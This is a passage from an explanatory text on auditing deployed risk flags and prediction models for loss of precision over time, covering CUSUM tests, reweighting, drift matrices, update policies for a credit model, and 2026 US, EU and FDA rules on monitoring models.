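A long period of good precision also makes this test slow to detect a later fall. After 400 flagged patients at 88% precision, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.0001, and it has to grow back from there. The usual solution is to reset the stake to 1 whenever it drops below 1, which makes the test a *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart. At the Dutch rate of about 200 flagged patients a year, a threshold of 20 would give a false alarm roughly once every four or five years. It would detect a fall to 80% after about 90 flagged patients on average, or five months. The reset removes the lifetime guarantee,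 since any CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, but this is usually acceptable for a flag in long-term use.

These tests use each outcome as soon as it arrives, unlike control charts with fixed subsets. They can't shorten the label delay. They also assume that the 88% precision measured on the holdout is accurate, so if it was high by chance, they will raise alarms when nothing has changed.

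### Splitting a loss by reweighting

Once the audit has found a loss of precision, the next step is to work out how much of it comes from a change in the mix of cases and how much from a change in the relation between features and outcome. Reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones separates the two effects.

Suppose a leaf had 200 patients in the holdout, and 156 of them died, a precision of 78%. In the later period it has another 200, and 122 die, a precision of 61%. The hospital recorded who was on a ventilator:

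| | Holdout patients | Holdout deaths | Later patients | Later deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 120 | 108 (90%) | 60 | 51 (85%) |
| Not on a ventilator | 80 | 48 (60%) | 140 | 71 (51%) |

The share of patients on a ventilator has halved from 60% to 30%, so each ventilated holdout patient gets a weight of $0.3/0.6=0.5$. Each of the others gets $0.7/0.4=1.75$. The weighted number of deaths is

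$$108\times0.5+48\times1.75=138,$$

which is 69% of 200. The old patients would have had a precision of 69% with the new mix, so the mix accounts for 9 of the 17 points lost. The other 8 points, from 69% to 61%, are a change in risk among patients with the same ventilator status.

The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 18 points, partly because the weights rely heavily on the 80 holdout patients who were not on a ventilator. The audit shows that precision fell, but it needs more patients to show whether the risks themselves have changed.

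With many features, the analyst can get the weights from a model that predicts whether a case is old or new, like the one in the veterans' hospital study. If the two samples are the same size, an old case that the model gives a 75% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3. Weighting works only for kinds of cases that appear in the old data, so it can't represent new patients with a disease that nobody in the old data had. A change in the mix that nobody recorded will also look like a change in risk, as with the borrowers who had changed jobs.

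### Estimating precision before the outcomes arrive

An analyst can calculate the 69% above from the later patients' features alone, without knowing which of them died. As an early estimate of current precision, it would have been 8 points too high, because reweighting assumes that the risks haven't changed.

Faults in the data cause a less obvious error. Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, more of the users really do listen less. In another, a computer fault fails to match half of the users to their listening records, so the system records their activity as zero. They compared the estimated F1 score with the true one:

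| What changed | Error if we assume no change | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Half of the records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting was almost exactly right when behaviour changed, but it was worse than doing nothing when the fault occurred. Before the fault, users with zero recorded activity were inactive and had a high risk of cancelling. After it, many of them were active listeners, but reweighting still counted them all as inactive.

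One solution is to recreate the fault in old data with known outcomes. If age is missing from 60% of new records, an auditor blanks it out in 60% of the old ones, then reweights the old records using only features the fault didn't affect. The same method can estimate how much performance a repair would restore, which helps engineers choose what to fix first. In tests with simulated faults, it generally improved performance estimates. But the main experiments assume that someone has already identified the fault, which may be the hardest part in practice.

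A hospital could have the same problem with the Dutch tree if staff stopped recording the coma score, because the tree treats a patient with no score as fully alert.

### Drift matrices

An audit of a single frozen rule can't show how soon the next version will need replacing. For this, Holzinger and Colletti use a *temporal drift matrix*. They train one model on all data up to the end of each period and test every model on every period. On periods that a model has trained on, they use only held-out cases. Here is an invented example for a flag that a bank rebuilds each year, always with the same coverage:

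| Built on data up to | Precision in 2022 | Precision in 2023 | Precision in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| 2023 | 71% | 71% | 61% |
| 2024 | 71% | 70% | 63% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the ordinary same-period holdout results. Cells to the right of it show how each version did in later years. Holzinger and Colletti summarise the matrix by a *decay* score, the average of the diagonal minus the average of the cells to its right. Here the decay is 68.7 − 63.7, or 5 points.

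This score can mislead when one year is harder than the others. Suppose all three versions had a precision of 72% in 2022, 71% in 2023 and 61% in 2024, so a version's age made no difference. The decay would still be 3.7 points, because 2024 makes up two of the three later cells but only one of the three cells on the diagonal.

### Harder cases or an outdated rule

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, avoid this by comparing versions within the same year. If $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy in period $\tau$ of a model trained in period $t$, their basic measure is

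$$g(t,\tau)=\frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}.$$

An audit can divide the old model's accuracy by that of a freshly trained model. For the 2022 flag in 2024, the ratio is 60/63, or 95%. The flag's precision has fallen by 12 points since 2022, but a new flag would recover only 3 of them. The claims study in Pennsylvania and New Jersey made a similar comparison between old and new models, using a difference instead of a ratio.

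Iovine and colleagues apply the measure to the American yearbook portraits. One model trained around 1970 was about 99% accurate on portraits from its own period and 77% accurate on later ones. Its score, an average version of the ratio, was about 90%, so models trained on the later years must have averaged about 86% accuracy. Of the 22-point drop, roughly 13 points reflect portraits that had become harder to classify, and 9 reflect the model's age.

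The 90% figure overstates the old model's performance because guessing is right about half the time on this task. The old model scored 27 points above guessing and the new ones about 36, so the old model kept only about three-quarters of the achievable gain. The same correction for a risk flag subtracts the base rate from both precisions before dividing. If the base rate is 20%, the ratio for the 2022 flag becomes 40/43, or 93%.

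The *stability horizon* is the longest time gap at which an old model's performance, divided by a new one's, stays above a chosen limit. On satellite images, one model's horizon averaged 5.1 years, but the limit was only 60%. Under that limit, a flag with a precision of 42% would count as reliable even if a new flag could reach nearly 70%.

A second measure, the *drift horizon*, takes the difference between each year's accuracy and the starting accuracy, subtracts a small tolerance, and adds up the results over the years. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With a tolerance of 2 points and a threshold of 15, a model that is 5, 8 and 10 points below its starting accuracy in successive years has running totals of 3, 9 and 17, so the alarm comes in the third year. The method is much like a CUSUM chart, but the analyst chooses the threshold, which doesn't correspond to a known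 false alarm rate. It also counts improvements as drift.

All of these measures require outcomes from the later period, and the comparison with a new model requires enough outcomes to train that model. A new model trained on too little data will perform poorly, which will make the old one look good by comparison.

### When to update a credit model

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares four update policies on 1.35 million American loans. The study trained XGBoost on loans issued before 2010 and followed it through yearly groups up to 2018. Its scale for the burden of updating assigns 5 units to a retraining and 1 to a recalibration. *Volatility* is the average size of the yearly change in AUC, up or down, plus the same average for calibration error.

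| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. This achieved about 60% of the AUC improvement from yearly retraining, using roughly a quarter of the resources. Under the paper's weights, these three updates add up to 7 units. The reported total of 12 probably includes the first training run, which is not counted for the "never update" policy.

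Rahman and Tabassum emphasise, on thin evidence, that the triggered policy had the lowest volatility. They chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they scored it, and the 95% intervals for the triggered policy (0.026 to 0.069) and yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066) are almost identical. Low volatility also isn't clearly desirable, since a model that improves sharply after retraining scores worse on volatility than one that is equally bad every year.

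The policy triggers an update only if the features have drifted far enough, even when calibration has visibly failed. It would therefore miss a change in borrowers' risk that left their features unchanged. A safer policy would let a confirmed loss of precision trigger an update on its own.

The experiment also optimistically treats the outcomes of one year's loans as known in time to update the model for the next year. If loans run for several years, a lender would still be waiting for most of these outcomes. This favours policies that update often, so the real advantage of yearly retraining is probably smaller than the measured one.

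### US banks

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 supervisory guidance on model risk for American banks, with the text in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The new guidance covers most of the audit in general terms. Testing may include "out-of-time" data, outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened, and monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change. If results drift outside the bank's own limits, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted". The same principles apply to models bought from vendors.

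The guidance is not compulsory. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no minimum frequency or sample size and doesn't specify an acceptable loss of precision.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national banks' regulator, excludes from its definition of a model "deterministic rule-based processes" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that a tree search found in past data has a statistical basis, so it probably counts as a model. A fraud rule that an analyst wrote from experience may not, though it can lose precision just as fast.

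The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for examining banks' use of these systems, but according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it adds no requirements.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding and requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime (Article 72). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Systems for detecting financial fraud are not. The Act also doesn't cover rules that people wrote entirely by hand, so its boundary is similar to the American one.

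The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act would have made the template binding.

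It is less clear what applies before those dates. The amendment postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk but not Article 72, which Digital Policy Alert lists as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. Without those rules in force, the duty probably has little effect yet.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit flag from 2025 without the monitoring duty, as long as it didn't significantly change the flag's design. The exemption favours the oldest flags, which most need an audit.

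### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles software updates mainly through a *predetermined change control plan*, covered in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). When a manufacturer first applies for approval, it describes future changes to its software and the tests each change must pass. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan exactly.

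A plan for updating a risk flag could state that the manufacturer will recalculate the death rate in each leaf from new patients every year, and will release the new rates only if they predict better on a later holdout. Writing the criteria in advance prevents the manufacturer from choosing them after seeing the results.

A separate FDA document on the whole life cycle of AI devices encourages manufacturers to monitor devices in use for problems such as drift, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, another law firm's summary. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance. Such guidance consists of recommendations for manufacturers, so it may not cover a rule that a hospital develops for its own patients.

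### Checks by subgroup

None of these texts clearly requires measuring a flag's later precision by subgroup. The American bank guidance doesn't mention subgroups in its sections on testing, validation and monitoring. The FDA's life-cycle document only recommends validation "across representative populations", and this mainly concerns the device before its release.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring such an audit. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and state in their technical documentation how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The 2026 amendment also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they can't detect or correct bias in any other way. But these duties protect groups of people and don't cover the leaves of a decision tree, so a provider could meet them without checking whether its tree's riskiest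 leaf had lost precision.

Even a hospital willing to audit its risk flag would need a lot of data. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients flagged by the Dutch tree, detecting a fall from 88% to 80% within that group would take about 13,000 admissions, more than the 12,143 in the Dutch study's five and a half years of data.
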